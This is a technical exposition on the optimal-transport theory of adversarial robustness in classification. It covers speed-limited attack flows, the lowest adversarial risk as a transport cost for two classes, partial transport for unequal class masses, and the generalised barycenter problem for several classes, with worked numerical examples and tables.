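The path raises the loss as fast as possible without exceeding speed 1. The sign function appears because of how the attack measures distance. If speed means the fastest change in any single pixel, the loss rises fastest when every pixel changes at full speed, in the direction given by the sign of the loss's partial derivative with respect to that pixel.

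The result also extends from a single input to a distribution. The corresponding path through the space of distributions consists of particles that each follow a flow of the kind just described. This is a continuous-time counterpart of the pointwise formula. Under a hard budget, the adversary gains nothing by coordinating how it moves different inputs.

An earlier method that Weigand and colleagues discuss instead follows the ordinary gradient flow in W_2 and stops while the distribution is still within the permitted distance. Each input moves at a speed equal to the length of the gradient, so inputs on steep parts of the loss travel far and those on flat parts hardly move. In the speed-limited flow, every input with a non-zero gradient can travel at full speed. Here again, the W_2 method limits only the average movement, while the speed-limited flow limits the movement of every input.

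Both flows need a smooth loss, since the 0-1 loss of a hard classifier has zero gradient almost everywhere. They are also local, so a path that begins on the slope of a small peak in the loss ends at that peak, even when a higher one lies within the budget. The loss such an attack reaches is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case loss of f.

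## Two equally likely classes: the lowest possible error as a transport cost

An adversary attacking a fixed classifier looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary. A learner who may use any classifier can move the boundary, but the distance between the classes limits how far it can be from both. For two equally frequent classes and a hard budget ε, Bhagoji et al. and Pydi and Jog express the lowest possible error as a single transport cost. If the classes are not equally frequent, some mass is left unmatched, and partial transport is needed instead.

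Let P and Q be the input distributions of classes 1 and 2, each scaled to total mass 1, so that μ_1 = P/2 and μ_2 = Q/2.

### Conflicting inputs

An input x of class 1 and an input x' of class 2 conflict if the adversary can turn both into the same input z, which means that their ε-balls meet. In Euclidean space this happens exactly when x and x' are at most 2ε apart, because the adversary can then move both to their midpoint. The 2ε condition can fail in spaces where some pairs of points have no midpoint. For example, if a pixel takes only whole-number values and ε = 1.5, the values 0 and 3 are exactly 2ε apart, but they don't conflict because the adversary can raise 0 only to 1 and lower 3 only to 2.

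Let D be the smallest probability, over all couplings of P and Q, that a pair does not conflict. This is the transport cost for a cost of 0 on conflicting pairs and 1 on all others. The theorem is

lowest adversarial risk = ½(1 − D).

At ε = 0 only identical inputs conflict, so D is the total variation distance and the formula gives the Bayes error. In the earlier two-class example on the line, D is ½ for every budget below ½ and drops to 0 at ε = ½, so the formula gives the same errors of ¼ and ½ found there.

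D is not a distance, because it violates the triangle inequality. Pydi and Jog give the example of point masses at 0, 2ε and 4ε, where each neighbouring pair conflicts but the outer two don't.

### Why no classifier does better

Take any soft classifier f and any coupling π of P and Q. Write w_1(x) for the largest loss that the adversary can cause at a class 1 input x, and w_2(x') for the same quantity at a class 2 input x'. If x and x' conflict, both can reach some z. The loss there is 1 − f_1(z) for class 1 and 1 − f_2(z) for class 2. These add up to 1, so

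w_1(x) + w_2(x') ≥ 1 for every conflicting pair.

For any other pair the sum is at least 0. Averaging over π gives

∫ w_1 dP + ∫ w_2 dQ ≥ 1 − π(the pair does not conflict).

The adversarial risk of f is half the left-hand side, because each class has frequency ½. The inequality holds for every coupling, including the one with the fewest non-conflicting pairs, so the risk is at least ½(1 − D). This bound holds for any classifier f, even one that makes no errors without an attack.

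### A classifier that reaches the bound

Suppose each class has four equally weighted inputs on a line, class 1 at 0, 1, 2 and 6, and class 2 at 2.5, 3, 5 and 9. With ε = ½, inputs from different classes conflict if they are at most 1 apart. The conflicting pairs are 2 and 2.5, 2 and 3, and 6 and 5. A one-to-one pairing of the classes can include only two of these, because 2 can be paired only once. So D = ½, and the bound is ¼, or two errors among the eight inputs.

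The learner can make only two errors by accepting errors on the inputs at 2 and 6, since every conflict involves at least one of them. It labels everything within ½ of 0 or 1 as class 1 and everything else as class 2. The adversary can't change the learner's label for any of the other six inputs.

This always works for finite data, and Bhagoji and colleagues note that it is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem. In a graph whose edges all run between two sides, the largest number of edges that share no vertex equals the smallest number of vertices that touch every edge. Here the edges are conflicts, and the vertices in that smallest set are the inputs that the learner gives up.

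Strassen's theorem extends this to general distributions. For a closed set A, let A^r be the set of all points within distance r of A. Class 1 mass in A can conflict only with class 2 mass in A^(2ε). If there is more of the former than of the latter, the surplus has no conflicting partner in any coupling, so D ≥ P(A) − Q(A^(2ε)). Strassen's theorem adds that the largest surplus is exactly D:

D = sup over closed sets A of { P(A) − Q(A^(2ε)) }.

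This is Kantorovich duality with potentials that take only the values 0 and 1. The potential φ is 1 outside A, where the learner leaves class 1 inputs open to attack, and ψ is 1 outside A^(2ε), where it protects class 2 inputs.

Now let the classifier assign class 1 to A^ε and class 2 to the rest. A class 1 input in A is safe, because its whole ε-ball lies in A^ε. A class 2 input is in danger only if the adversary can push it into A^ε, which requires it to lie within 2ε of A. The adversarial risk is therefore at most

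½[1 − P(A) + Q(A^(2ε))] = ½[1 − (P(A) − Q(A^(2ε)))].

Choosing A with a surplus close enough to D brings the risk arbitrarily close to ½(1 − D). In the eight-point example, A consists of the points 0 and 1, which make up half of class 1 and have no class 2 input within distance 1.

Bhagoji and colleagues also claim that some classifier reaches the bound exactly. They start from an optimal coupling and the class 2 inputs whose partners don't conflict with them. In the example, pairing 2 with 2.5 and 6 with 5 leaves 3 and 9 as the inputs of this kind. The learner protects both, so it has to give up 2, which conflicts with 3. It can then protect 2's partner, 2.5, which ends this chain of choices. The conflict between 6 and 5 adds one more error. Such a chain can never reach a class 1 input that lacks a conflicting partner. If it did, swapping partners along the chain would create an extra conflicting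 pair, so the coupling would not have been optimal. In a continuous space, the proof doesn't establish that the resulting regions are measurable. Pydi and Jog's 2022 paper settles the question of existence for finite-dimensional space.

### Assumptions on the space and the attack

Bhagoji and colleagues allow the adversary any set N(x) of permitted replacements for x, so their framework also covers attacks that erase pixels. The natural and the attacked inputs must each lie in a Polish space, which is a space that has a countable dense subset and whose topology comes from a complete metric. Each N(x) must be non-empty and closed, and N must be upper hemicontinuous, which means that any open set containing N(x) also contains N(y) for every y close enough to x. Together these conditions ensure that a pair of inputs that does not conflict still does not conflict after a small enough shift. Duality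 and the existence of an optimal coupling depend on this property. Closed balls in Euclidean space satisfy all the conditions.

Pydi and Jog define their adversaries in a Hilbert space, which may have infinitely many dimensions, but their proof uses the compactness of closed balls, so as written it covers only finite dimensions. They also restrict the learner to closed decision regions and show that this does not raise the lowest possible error.

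### When the classes become indistinguishable

The lowest possible error reaches ½ when D = 0. Pydi and Jog show that this happens exactly when W_∞(P, Q) ≤ 2ε. The bound is 2ε because the adversary can move points in both classes by up to ε. For classes with densities on the real line, the condition is that their quantile functions never differ by more than 2ε.

Other Wasserstein distances give only bounds. A pair more than 2ε apart has (d/2ε)^p > 1, so the share of such pairs is at most the average of (d/2ε)^p, and

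lowest adversarial risk ≥ ½[1 − (W_p(P, Q)/2ε)^p].

This bound can be very loose. In the example with one class at 0 and 1 and the other at 1 and 2, W_1 is 1. The bound at ε = ½ is therefore 0, although the true value is ½.

The theorem also doesn't hold for an adversary whose budget limits the average move. Let class 1 be uniform on [0, 1] and class 2 a point mass at 0. With a W_1 budget of ¼ per class, the adversary can halve every class 1 position and spread class 2 evenly over [0, ½]. The classes then coincide, and the error is ½. If every move is instead limited to ¼, only class 1 inputs up to ½ can be made to coincide with class 2 inputs, and the lowest error is ¼. Pydi and Jog use the same two distributions with ε = ¾ to show that the adversaries differ, but at that budget their own theorem puts both errors at ½. They leave open whether some other transport cost describes the average-budget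 case.

### Two Gaussian classes

Let class 1 be normally distributed with mean −1 and variance 1, and class 2 with mean 1 and variance 1. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function. To find D, Pydi and Jog propose a coupling and a classifier, then check that both give the same value.

To build the coupling, we shift the class 2 density left by 2ε, to mean 1 − 2ε. For ε up to 1, the shifted density overlaps the class 1 density in an area of 2Φ(−(1 − ε)). We pair the class 1 mass in this overlap with the class 2 mass exactly 2ε to its right, so these pairs conflict. The remaining mass can be paired in any way. Any classifier therefore has error at least Φ(−(1 − ε)).

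For the classifier, put the boundary at 0. A class 1 input fails under attack if it lies above −ε, which has probability Φ(−(1 − ε)), and class 2 is the mirror image. The two values agree, so

lowest adversarial risk = Φ(−(1 − ε)) for 0 ≤ ε ≤ 1.

The lowest possible error is 15.9% at ε = 0, 30.9% at ε = 0.5 and 50% at ε = 1. From there on it stays at 50%, and a classifier that always gives the same answer is optimal.

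The order-preserving plan, which is optimal for squared distance, would shift all of class 1 by 2, so for ε < 1 no pair would conflict and the bound would be 0. A plan that maximizes conflicts instead places many pairs just within reach, however far apart the rest are.

Bhagoji and colleagues solve the case of N(−m, Σ) and N(m, Σ) in any dimension, for an adversary who may add any vector z from a closed, convex, symmetric set. The best attack shifts class 1 by z and class 2 by −z, leaving Gaussians centred at −(m − z) and m − z. The lowest error is Φ(−α), where

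α = min over permitted z of √((m − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − z)),

and a linear classifier reaches it. If Σ is the identity and the adversary may change each feature by at most ε, then α² = Σ_i max(|m_i| − ε, 0)². Any feature whose class means lie within 2ε of each other becomes worthless, however many such features there are.

### Boundaries that move with the budget

The best boundary between N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) stays at 0 until ε is so large that no classifier can beat guessing, because the variances are equal. Pydi and Jog also treat a wide and a narrow Gaussian with the same mean, such as N(0, 4) and N(0, 1). The best classifier assigns an interval [−m, m] to the narrow class and the two tails to the wide class. Under attack, narrow-class inputs are still classified correctly if |x| < m − ε, and wide-class inputs if |x| > m + ε. At the best m, the wide density at m + ε equals the narrow density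 at m − ε, because moving the boundary slightly outwards saves as much narrow mass as it loses wide mass.

Without an adversary, m is 1.36 and the error is 33.9%. At ε = 0.5, m is 2.35 and the error is 45.5%.

The matching coupling has five pieces. In each outer tail, mass from the narrow density beyond m − ε moves outwards by 2ε, where it fits under the wide density. Around the centre, where the narrow density is higher, mass from the wide density stays in place. In the two zones between, an order-preserving map moves mass from the wide density inwards by at most 2ε. If the means also differ, the same construction works with two unequal boundaries.

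For uniform classes on intervals I and J, with I the shorter, the best classifier assigns the class on I to every point within ε of I. The lowest error is half the share of J that lies within 2ε of I. The printed theorem omits the half, but the proof yields it. With I = [−½, ½] and J = [−2, 2], the error is 12.5% at ε = 0, 25% at ε = 0.25 and 50% at ε = 0.75. Pydi and Jog also solve the case of symmetric triangular distributions, where the best region for the narrower class is an interval or a half-line, depending on the distance between the peaks.

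### Dohmatob's adversarial total variation

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) gives a second interpretation of D. It defines the adversarial total variation as the smallest probability, over couplings, that two inputs lie further apart than a given threshold. If the threshold is 2ε and the space has midpoints, this equals the smallest ordinary total variation that the adversary can leave between the classes after moving every input by at most ε. The adversary achieves this by moving both members of each conflicting pair to their midpoint. An adversary who moves first, without knowing the classifier, can therefore force an error of ½(1 − D).

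Such an adversary may have to split mass. In an example of Dohmatob's, rescaled here to ε = ½, class 1 has mass ⅓ at each of −1, 0 and 1, and class 2 has mass ½ at each of −1 and 1. The adversary can make the two classes coincide if it sends half of the mass at 0 to −½ and half to ½. If it must send all the mass at each position to a single destination, it can only reduce the total variation between the classes to ⅙, which lets the learner reach an error of 5/12. Splitting mass gives the adversary no advantage when both classes have densities.

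Dohmatob also considers attacks that add one fixed vector to every point in a class. In the notation used here, the lowest error is at least ½(1 − TV(P, Q + z)) for every vector z of length at most 2ε, where TV is total variation and Q + z is Q shifted by z. He connects this to universal perturbations, which are single small patterns that fool a classifier on many images. For Gaussians with equal covariances, the best shift makes the bound exact. For N(0, 4) against N(0, 1), any shift reduces the overlap, so the best bound is the unshifted 33.9%, while the true lowest error at ε = 0.5 is 45.5%.

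His high-dimensional bounds need only a limit on how far inputs stray from the centre of their class. Let α(t) bound the probability, in either class, of lying further than t from the centre, and let d be the distance between the two centres. If two inputs are more than ε apart, at least one of them lies more than (ε − d)/2 from its centre. This is true under any coupling, so for ε ≥ d

lowest adversarial risk ≥ ½ − α((ε − d)/2).

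For Gaussians with n independent features of variance σ² and a limit of ε on the change in each feature, this becomes ½ − 2n·exp(−(ε − d)²/(8σ²)), where d is the largest difference between the class means in any feature. (The formula printed for this example has a different constant and the wrong sign in the exponent.)

Dohmatob attributes the result to the concentration of measure in high dimensions, but the bound slowly weakens as n grows. With n = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, it is positive only when ε > d + 8σ, whereas the exact Gaussian formula already gives an error of ½ at ε = d/2. The bound is loose partly because he uses a threshold of ε, while the exact theorem uses 2ε. For N(−1, 1) against N(1, 1) at ε = 1, that choice alone lowers the bound from 50% to 30.9%.

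A second bound uses moments instead of the tail condition. If v is the mean squared distance of inputs from their class centre, averaged over the two classes, then for ε > d the lowest possible error is at least ½(1 − 4v/(ε − d)²). With n features of unit variance and Euclidean attacks, v = n, so the bound is positive only if ε exceeds d + 2√n.

These bounds are useful when the exact distributions are unknown. They also apply to classifiers that make no ordinary test errors, as in the eight-point example, where the classes don't overlap and the lowest adversarial error is 25%. Several earlier papers derived adversarial examples from ordinary test error, by showing that when data concentrate in high dimensions, almost every input lies near one that the classifier already gets wrong. That argument only works if the classifier makes some ordinary errors.

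### The best robust classifier and the ordinary Bayes classifier

The lowest adversarial error is never larger than the adversarial error of the ordinary Bayes classifier, which is best without an attack. Dohmatob warns against confusing the two and gives two Gaussians with equal variances on a line as a case where the first is strictly smaller. By Pydi and Jog's result, this happens only when ε exceeds half the distance between the means. For ε up to that value, the midpoint boundary is best both with and without an attack.

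Other examples show a gap sooner. The example in the last row of the table has 26 independent features of unit variance, one with class means ±1 and 25 with class means ±0.2. The adversary may change each feature by up to 0.3.

| Classes and budget | Best robust classifier, attacked | Bayes classifier, attacked | Best robust classifier, no attack | Bayes classifier, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
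| N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), ε = 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), ε = 1.5 | 50% | 69.1% | 50% | 15.9% |
| N(0, 4) and N(0, 1), ε = 0.5 | 45.5% | 51.9% | 38.9% | 33.9% |
| 26 features, ε = 0.3 | 24.2% | 44.4% | 15.9% | 7.9% |

In the last case, the Bayes classifier gains a lot from the 25 weak features, but the adversary can reverse each of them. The best robust classifier uses only the strong feature. It makes twice as many errors as the Bayes classifier without an attack, but little more than half as many under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute this trade-off to a mismatch between the geometry of the data and that of the attack. When the attack is measured with the same distance that appears in the Gaussian density, the same linear classifier is optimal at every budget up to the point where the classes merge.

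Dohmatob suggests that practitioners should replace adversarial training with ordinary training on adversarially augmented data. His formulas only partly support this. Under an optimal attack, the lowest ordinary error on the attacked data equals the lowest adversarial risk, but a classifier that achieves this error need not be robust. For example, if the classes are N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) and ε = 1.5, an optimal attack shifts both to N(0, 1), so every classifier has an error of 50% on the attacked data. This includes the classifier with its boundary at 0, but an adversary who knows that classifier can raise its error to 69.1%.

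## Classes of unequal mass and partial transport

The formula ½(1 − D) requires two equally frequent classes. Suppose instead that class 1 has mass 0.6, all at position 0 on a line, and class 2 has mass 0.4, all at position 1. With a budget of ½, the adversary can move both classes to ½. If P and Q are the classes scaled to mass 1, then D = 0 and the formula gives an error of ½. But a learner who always answers "class 1" is wrong only 40% of the time, whatever the adversary does.

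The scaling causes this mistake because it discards the class frequencies. Without scaling, a coupling has μ_1 and μ_2 as its marginals, so it can exist only if they have the same total mass. If their masses are 0.6 and 0.4, there is no coupling, and García Trillos and colleagues set the transport cost to infinity in such cases. This keeps the class frequencies fixed during an attack, but an infinite cost doesn't measure how close the two classes are to each other. The adversary only needs to bring parts of the two classes together, which is a partial transport problem.

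### Matching part of each class

Let c_12(x, x') be the cheapest cost of bringing an input x of class 1 and an input x' of class 2 to a common point:

c_12(x, x') = inf over z of { c(x, z) + c(x', z) }.

A partial plan π pairs some of the mass of class 1 with an equal amount of class 2. Its marginals must stay below μ_1 and μ_2, so π never uses more mass in any region than the class has there. The rest of each class stays unmatched. The value of the classification game is

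max over partial plans π of ∫ (1 − c_12(x, x')) dπ(x, x').

To derive this, we let the adversary move first, which doesn't change the value when the learner may use soft classifiers. After the attack, the learner does best by predicting the class with more mass at each point, so the error is the total mass that ν_1 and ν_2 have in common. Each unit of this common mass at a point z came from some x in class 1 and some x' in class 2, and these pairs form a partial plan π whose mass equals the error. The adversary's transport cost for bringing these pairs together is at least ∫ c_12 dπ, so the payoff is at most ∫ (1 − c_12) dπ.

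Conversely, the adversary can take any partial plan π, move both points of each pair to the location that minimizes their total transport cost, and leave everything else in place. The error is then at least the mass of π, and the attack's transport cost is ∫ c_12 dπ. Each class keeps its original mass.

Kim and Kwon reach the same formula by setting K = 2 in the multiclass problem, and they identify it as an instance of the optimal partial transport problem that Caffarelli and McCann introduced. They add that García Trillos and colleagues had already used the equivalence implicitly.

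### When a match pays

A matched pair adds 1 − c_12 to the payoff per unit of mass, so matching increases the payoff only if c_12 is below 1. Under the hard-budget cost, c_12 is 0 for conflicting pairs and infinite for all others, so the adversary matches as much conflicting mass as it can.

For costs that depend on distance, the threshold sets a maximum range. Suppose c(x, x') = h(x − x') for a symmetric convex function h. Kim and Kwon show that the cheapest meeting point is the midpoint, because moving the meeting point away from it saves one input less than it costs the other. Hence

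c_12(x, x') = 2h((x − x')/2).

For the power cost (d/ε)^p, this equals 2(d/2ε)^p, which is below 1 when the inputs are less than 2^(1 − 1/p)·ε apart. This maximum distance is ε for p = 1, about 1.41ε for p = 2 and about 1.68ε for p = 4. As p grows, it approaches 2ε, the maximum distance under the hard budget.

A pair of inputs may stay unmatched even if its cost is below 1. In the example with masses 0.6 and 0.4, at least 0.2 of class 1 must stay unmatched, however low the costs are. The adversary may also gain more by matching one of the two inputs with a different input.

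### Fixing the amount of matched mass

Another way to pose the problem is to fix the matched mass m and look for the cheapest partial plan with exactly that mass:

U(m) = min over partial plans π of mass m of ∫ c_12 dπ.

The value of the game is then the largest possible m − U(m), where m is the error that the attack forces and U(m) is its transport cost. This form separates the two quantities, which the payoff combines.

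As an example, remove the class 2 input at 9 from the eight inputs used earlier to illustrate the conflict theorem. This leaves class 1 with inputs at 0, 1, 2 and 6, and class 2 with inputs at 2.5, 3 and 5, each with mass 1/7. Let c be squared distance, so that c_12 = d²/2.

| Matched mass m | Cheapest pairs | U(m) | Extra cost per unit of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 2 with 2.5 | 0.018 | 0.125 |
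| 2/7 | 2 with 2.5, 6 with 5 | 0.089 | 0.5 |
| 3/7 | 1 with 2.5, 2 with 3, 6 with 5 | 0.304 | 1.5 |

The adversary stops at two pairs, because a third would add 1.5 per unit of mass to the transport cost and gain only 1. The third pair would match 1 with 2.5, at a cost of 1.125, and force the input at 2 to switch to 3, which adds another 0.375. With two pairs, the attack forces an error of 2/7, or 28.6%, and the value of the game is 2/7 − 0.089 = 0.196.

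Each further unit of matched mass costs at least as much as the one before, so U is convex. The multiplier α is the extra cost per unit at which the adversary stops. Replacing the 1 in the game's formula by α gives

V(α) = min over partial plans π of ∫ (c_12 − α) dπ,

and the two problems have the same solution when m is the mass that the adversary matches at α. Kim and Kwon write this mass as m(α). If the solution is unique for each α, then m(α) is the negative of the slope of V and grows continuously from 0 to the mass of the rarer class, and the two minimum values satisfy

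V(α) + α·m(α) = U(m(α)).

With finitely many inputs, m(α) changes in jumps as α varies. In the example, every α between 0.5 and 1.5 gives two matched pairs. At α = 1.5, adding the third match leaves the objective unchanged, so the adversary can match any mass from 2/7 to 3/7 equally well.

The classification game has α = 1 because an error raises the loss by 1. If the transport cost is λc instead of c, the adversary's best plan is the one for α = 1/λ, where λ plays the same role as the Lagrange multiplier in the attack on a fixed classifier. When the adversary has a total budget ρ for transport cost instead of a penalty, minimising over λ, as in the earlier duality argument, shows that the lowest possible worst-case error is the largest m with U(m) ≤ ρ. In the seven-input example, this error is 2/7 for a budget of 0.089. The two classes share this budget, whereas the average-budget question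 that Pydi and Jog left open in 2019 gives each class its own.

### Balancing the classes with an isolated point

Software and theorems for ordinary transport expect equal masses. Kim and Kwon credit Caffarelli and McCann with a reduction that restores the balance by adding one isolated point to the space, where unmatched mass can go. In the classification game it can take the following form:

- Add mass |μ_2| to class 1 and mass |μ_1| to class 2, both at the isolated point. Each class now has total mass 1.
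- Charge c_12 for matching two ordinary inputs, ½ for matching an ordinary input with the isolated point, and 0 for matching the isolated point with itself.

Leaving two inputs unmatched costs ½ + ½ = 1, so matching them with each other is cheaper exactly when c_12 < 1. Let T be the ordinary transport cost between the enlarged classes. A partial plan of mass m leaves mass 1 − 2m unmatched in the two classes together, at a cost of ½ − m. Adding the cost of the matched pairs gives

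T = min over π of { ∫ c_12 dπ + ½ − m } = ½ − value of the game.

The isolated point always has enough mass to absorb whatever a partial plan leaves unmatched, and any surplus there is matched to itself at zero transport cost. García Trillos and colleagues add a similar "ghost element" in the multiclass problem, where the mass constraints are more complicated because an attack may group any subset of the classes.

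Kim and Kwon also balance the masses without an extra point, by adding the unmatched part of each class to the other class at the same position. For the masses 0.6 and 0.4, this puts an extra 0.2 of class 2 at position 0, so both classes have mass 0.6. The original partial plan, together with the added mass staying in place, is then an optimal ordinary plan. This method requires knowing the unmatched parts in advance, so it is more useful for proofs than for computation.

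### Masses 0.6 and 0.4 at distance 1

Under the hard-budget cost, the classes at positions 0 and 1 do not conflict if ε is below ½, and the lowest adversarial risk is 0. Once ε reaches ½, the adversary can move 0.4 of each class to the midpoint, where they are indistinguishable. The lowest risk jumps to 0.4 and stays at that value for every larger budget. No attack can raise the lowest risk above the frequency of the rarer class, since the learner can always predict the more frequent class.

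Now let the cost be d²/τ with τ = 1. Moving an input to the midpoint costs ¼, so c_12 is ½, which is below the threshold. The adversary again matches all of class 2 and again forces an error of 0.4. The attack costs 0.4 · ½ = 0.2, so the penalised value is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. For other values of τ, the results are:

| τ | Error forced by the attack | Transport cost | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
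| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

All four rows describe the same attack, with the same altered inputs and the same 40% error, and differ only in the transport cost. Reading the penalised value in the first row as an error rate would wrongly give 6.7%. Adding the transport cost of an optimal attack back to the penalised value recovers the error that the attack forces. If τ is below ½, the transport cost of matching exceeds the gain, so the adversary does nothing.

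For τ = 1, an optimal soft classifier for the learner assigns class 1 the probability 1 − z² at each z between 0 and 1. It assigns probability 1 to class 1 when z < 0 and to class 2 when z > 1. Moving a class 1 input from 0 to z causes a loss of z² at a transport cost of z², so the adversary gains nothing. Moving a class 2 input from 1 to z gains the adversary 2z(1 − z), which has a maximum of ½ at z = ½. No attack on this classifier therefore has a payoff above 0.4 · ½ = 0.2.

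Yet attacks with very different error rates reach that payoff. Moving only class 2 to the midpoint causes an error of 0.3 at a cost of 0.1. Also moving all of class 1 to position 1 raises the error to 0.9 and the cost to 0.7. Both are worst-case attacks in the penalised game, so the penalised value doesn't determine this classifier's error rate.

A hard classifier can't achieve 0.2. If it labels both original inputs correctly, its boundary lies at some t between 0 and 1, and the adversary's payoff is at least

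0.6(1 − t²) + 0.4(1 − (1 − t)²),

which is never below 0.4. If it mislabels either class, the payoff is at least 0.4 without any attack. Hard classifiers suffice for two classes under the hard budget, but this example shows that they do not suffice under squared distance.

### Strassen's theorem for unequal masses

The 2021 extension of Strassen's theorem by Pydi and Jog uses couplings between measures of unequal mass. If class 2 is the rarer class, such a coupling must use all of μ_2 and may use any part of μ_1 of the same mass. The theorem states that the smallest mass of pairs more than 2ε apart, over all such couplings, equals

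sup over sets A of { μ_2(A) − μ_1(A^(2ε)) }.

This is the largest amount by which the mass of class 2 inputs in any region exceeds the mass of class 1 inputs close enough to conflict with them. Subtracting it from the total mass of class 2 gives the largest conflicting mass, and hence the lowest adversarial risk. Under the hard budget, requiring the coupling to match all of class 2 doesn't change the result, because pairs that don't conflict contribute no error, just like unmatched inputs.

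In the seven-input example with ε = ½, let A be the class 2 inputs at 2.5 and 3, which have total mass 2/7. The only class 1 input within distance 1 of them is the one at 2, so the surplus is 1/7. The lowest risk is 3/7 − 1/7 = 2/7.

Pydi and Jog state the result for classification in terms of the ratio T = |μ_1|/|μ_2|, which is at least 1:

lowest adversarial risk = 1/(T + 1) · [1 − min over q of D(q, Q)].

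The minimum runs over all probability distributions q with q ≤ T·P. Choosing q means selecting a part of class 1 that has the same mass as class 2 and scaling it to mass 1. The adversary selects the part that conflicts most with class 2. The factor 1/(T + 1) is the frequency of class 2, so the risk cannot exceed it. When T = 1, the only choice is q = P, and the formula becomes ½(1 − D). In the example at the start of the section, T is 1.5 and all of class 1 is at one point, so again q = P. For ε ≥ ½, the formula gives 1/2.5 = 0.4.

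The proof, which Pydi describes in his thesis, starts from linear programming duality for measures on finitely many points, approximates general measures by such measures, and obtains an optimal coupling as a limit. A shorter proof adds enough mass to class 2 at an isolated point to balance the classes, and lets that point conflict with everything. Any set containing the point then conflicts with all of class 1 and has no surplus, so the version of the ordinary theorem for general closed conflict relations reduces to the formula above.

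Pydi and Jog's minimax theorem for equal class frequencies guarantees that a worst-case pair of attacked distributions exists in any metric space where every two points have a midpoint. Their version for unequal frequencies does not guarantee this. García Trillos and colleagues show that an optimal attack exists for any class masses if every closed ball is compact.

Unequal frequencies also change where the best boundary lies. Let class 1 be N(−1, 1) with frequency 0.6 and class 2 be N(1, 1) with frequency 0.4. For ε < 1, the adversary can shift the class means to −(1 − ε) and 1 − ε. The learner's best boundary against this attack is where the shifted densities, weighted by frequency, are equal:

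t = ln(1.5)/(2(1 − ε)).

A classifier with its boundary at t has the same error under the worst attack against it, because that attack pushes each class towards the boundary by ε. The classifier and the attack therefore form a saddle point.

| Budget ε | Best boundary | Lowest error | Lowest error if equally frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29.5% | 30.9% |
| 0.8 | 1.01 | 38.4% | 42.1% |
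| 1 | none (always class 1) | 40% | 50% |

When the classes are equally frequent, the boundary stays at 0. Here it moves towards the rarer class, class 2, as the budget grows, and by ε = 0.8 it has passed that class's mean. The best robust classifier then mislabels about half of class 2 even without an attack. Under attack it mislabels 79% of class 2 but only 11% of class 1, a difference that the overall error of 38.4% does not show.

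## Several classes: the generalised barycenter problem

With two classes, an optimal attack pairs inputs from one class with inputs from the other. With more classes, the adversary can also move inputs from three or more classes to the same point, where the learner classifies only one of them correctly. Mass used in such a group is no longer available for pairs, so the adversary has to choose how much of each class to put into each kind of group. García Trillos and colleagues express this choice as a single minimisation problem, based on how much of the data the learner can still classify correctly after an attack.

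### The learner's best reply to a fixed attack

Fix an attack with class measures ν_1, …, ν_K. The mass that a classifier f classifies correctly is

B(f, ν) = Σ_i ∫ f_i dν_i,

and its expected loss is 1 − B(f, ν).

The highest value of B that any classifier can reach is the total mass of the smallest measure λ that covers every attacked class, meaning that λ ≥ ν_i on every set and for every i. (From here on, λ is a measure and not the Lagrange multiplier of the earlier sections.) To see why, take any covering λ and any classifier f. Then

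Σ_i ∫ f_i dν_i ≤ Σ_i ∫ f_i dλ = λ(X),

because the probabilities f_i add up to 1 at every point. So no classifier gets more than λ(X) right. Now let λ have, at each point, the largest of the K class masses there. This λ covers every class, and the learner who always names the class with the most mass gets exactly λ(X) right.

In the following example, an attack has moved three classes to three locations:

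| Location | ν_1 | ν_2 | ν_3 | Smallest λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| b | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The learner predicts class 1 at a, class 2 at b and class 3 at c. This classifies 0.60 of the mass correctly, so the error is 0.40.

### The minimisation problem

An adversary who moves first wants B to be small after the learner's best reply, but also has to pay for transport. Its problem is therefore

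B\* = min over λ, ν_1, …, ν_K of { λ(X) + Σ_i C(μ_i, ν_i) }, subject to λ ≥ ν_i for every i.

This is the generalised barycenter problem. Since R(f, ν) − C(μ, ν) = 1 − [B(f, ν) + C(μ, ν)], the value of the game is

1 − B\*.

For soft classifiers the order of play doesn't matter, so this is also the value when the learner moves first. *Adversarial Robustness in Classification via the Lens of Optimal Transport* (Kim, 2023) states the identity as a formula for the adversarial risk. That is accurate under the hard-budget cost, but under other costs 1 − B\* is the penalised value rather than the adversarial risk.

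The more the attacked classes overlap, the less mass λ needs, but making them overlap adds to the transport cost. If the adversary moves nothing, the smallest λ gives the ordinary Bayes error. However much the classes overlap, λ must have at least as much mass as the most frequent class, so the value of the game can't exceed 1 minus that class's frequency.

Kim describes the two-class transport formula as an "accidental but intriguing observation" that the first papers left unexplained. This is a little harsh, because the argument about conflicting pairs explains why that formula holds. But that argument applies only to pairs, while the barycenter problem covers groups of every size.

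### How it differs from the classical barycenter

In a classical barycenter problem, all the measures have equal mass and each is transported onto the whole target, so only the transport cost matters. In the generalised problem, each class only has to be transported onto some part of λ, whose mass can vary and is added to the transport cost.

The three point masses at 0, 1 and 5 from the first section show the difference when each class has mass ⅓ and c is squared distance.

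| Attack | λ(X) | Transport cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave every class in place | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bring 0 and 1 together at ½ | ⅔ | ⅙ | ⅚ |
| Bring all three together at 2 | ⅓ | 4⅔ | 5 |

The last row is the classical solution. The second row, which leaves the class at 5 alone, solves the generalised problem. The value of the game is 1 − ⅚ = ⅙.

### Splitting the attack into groups of classes

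García Trillos and colleagues next divide λ according to which classes share each part of it. At location a in the first table, the class masses are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and λ can be drawn as a column of height 0.30. All three classes share the lowest 0.10, classes 1 and 2 share the next 0.10, and class 1 alone has the top 0.10. For any number of classes, the same division comes from sorting the classes by mass and cutting the column at each class's height.

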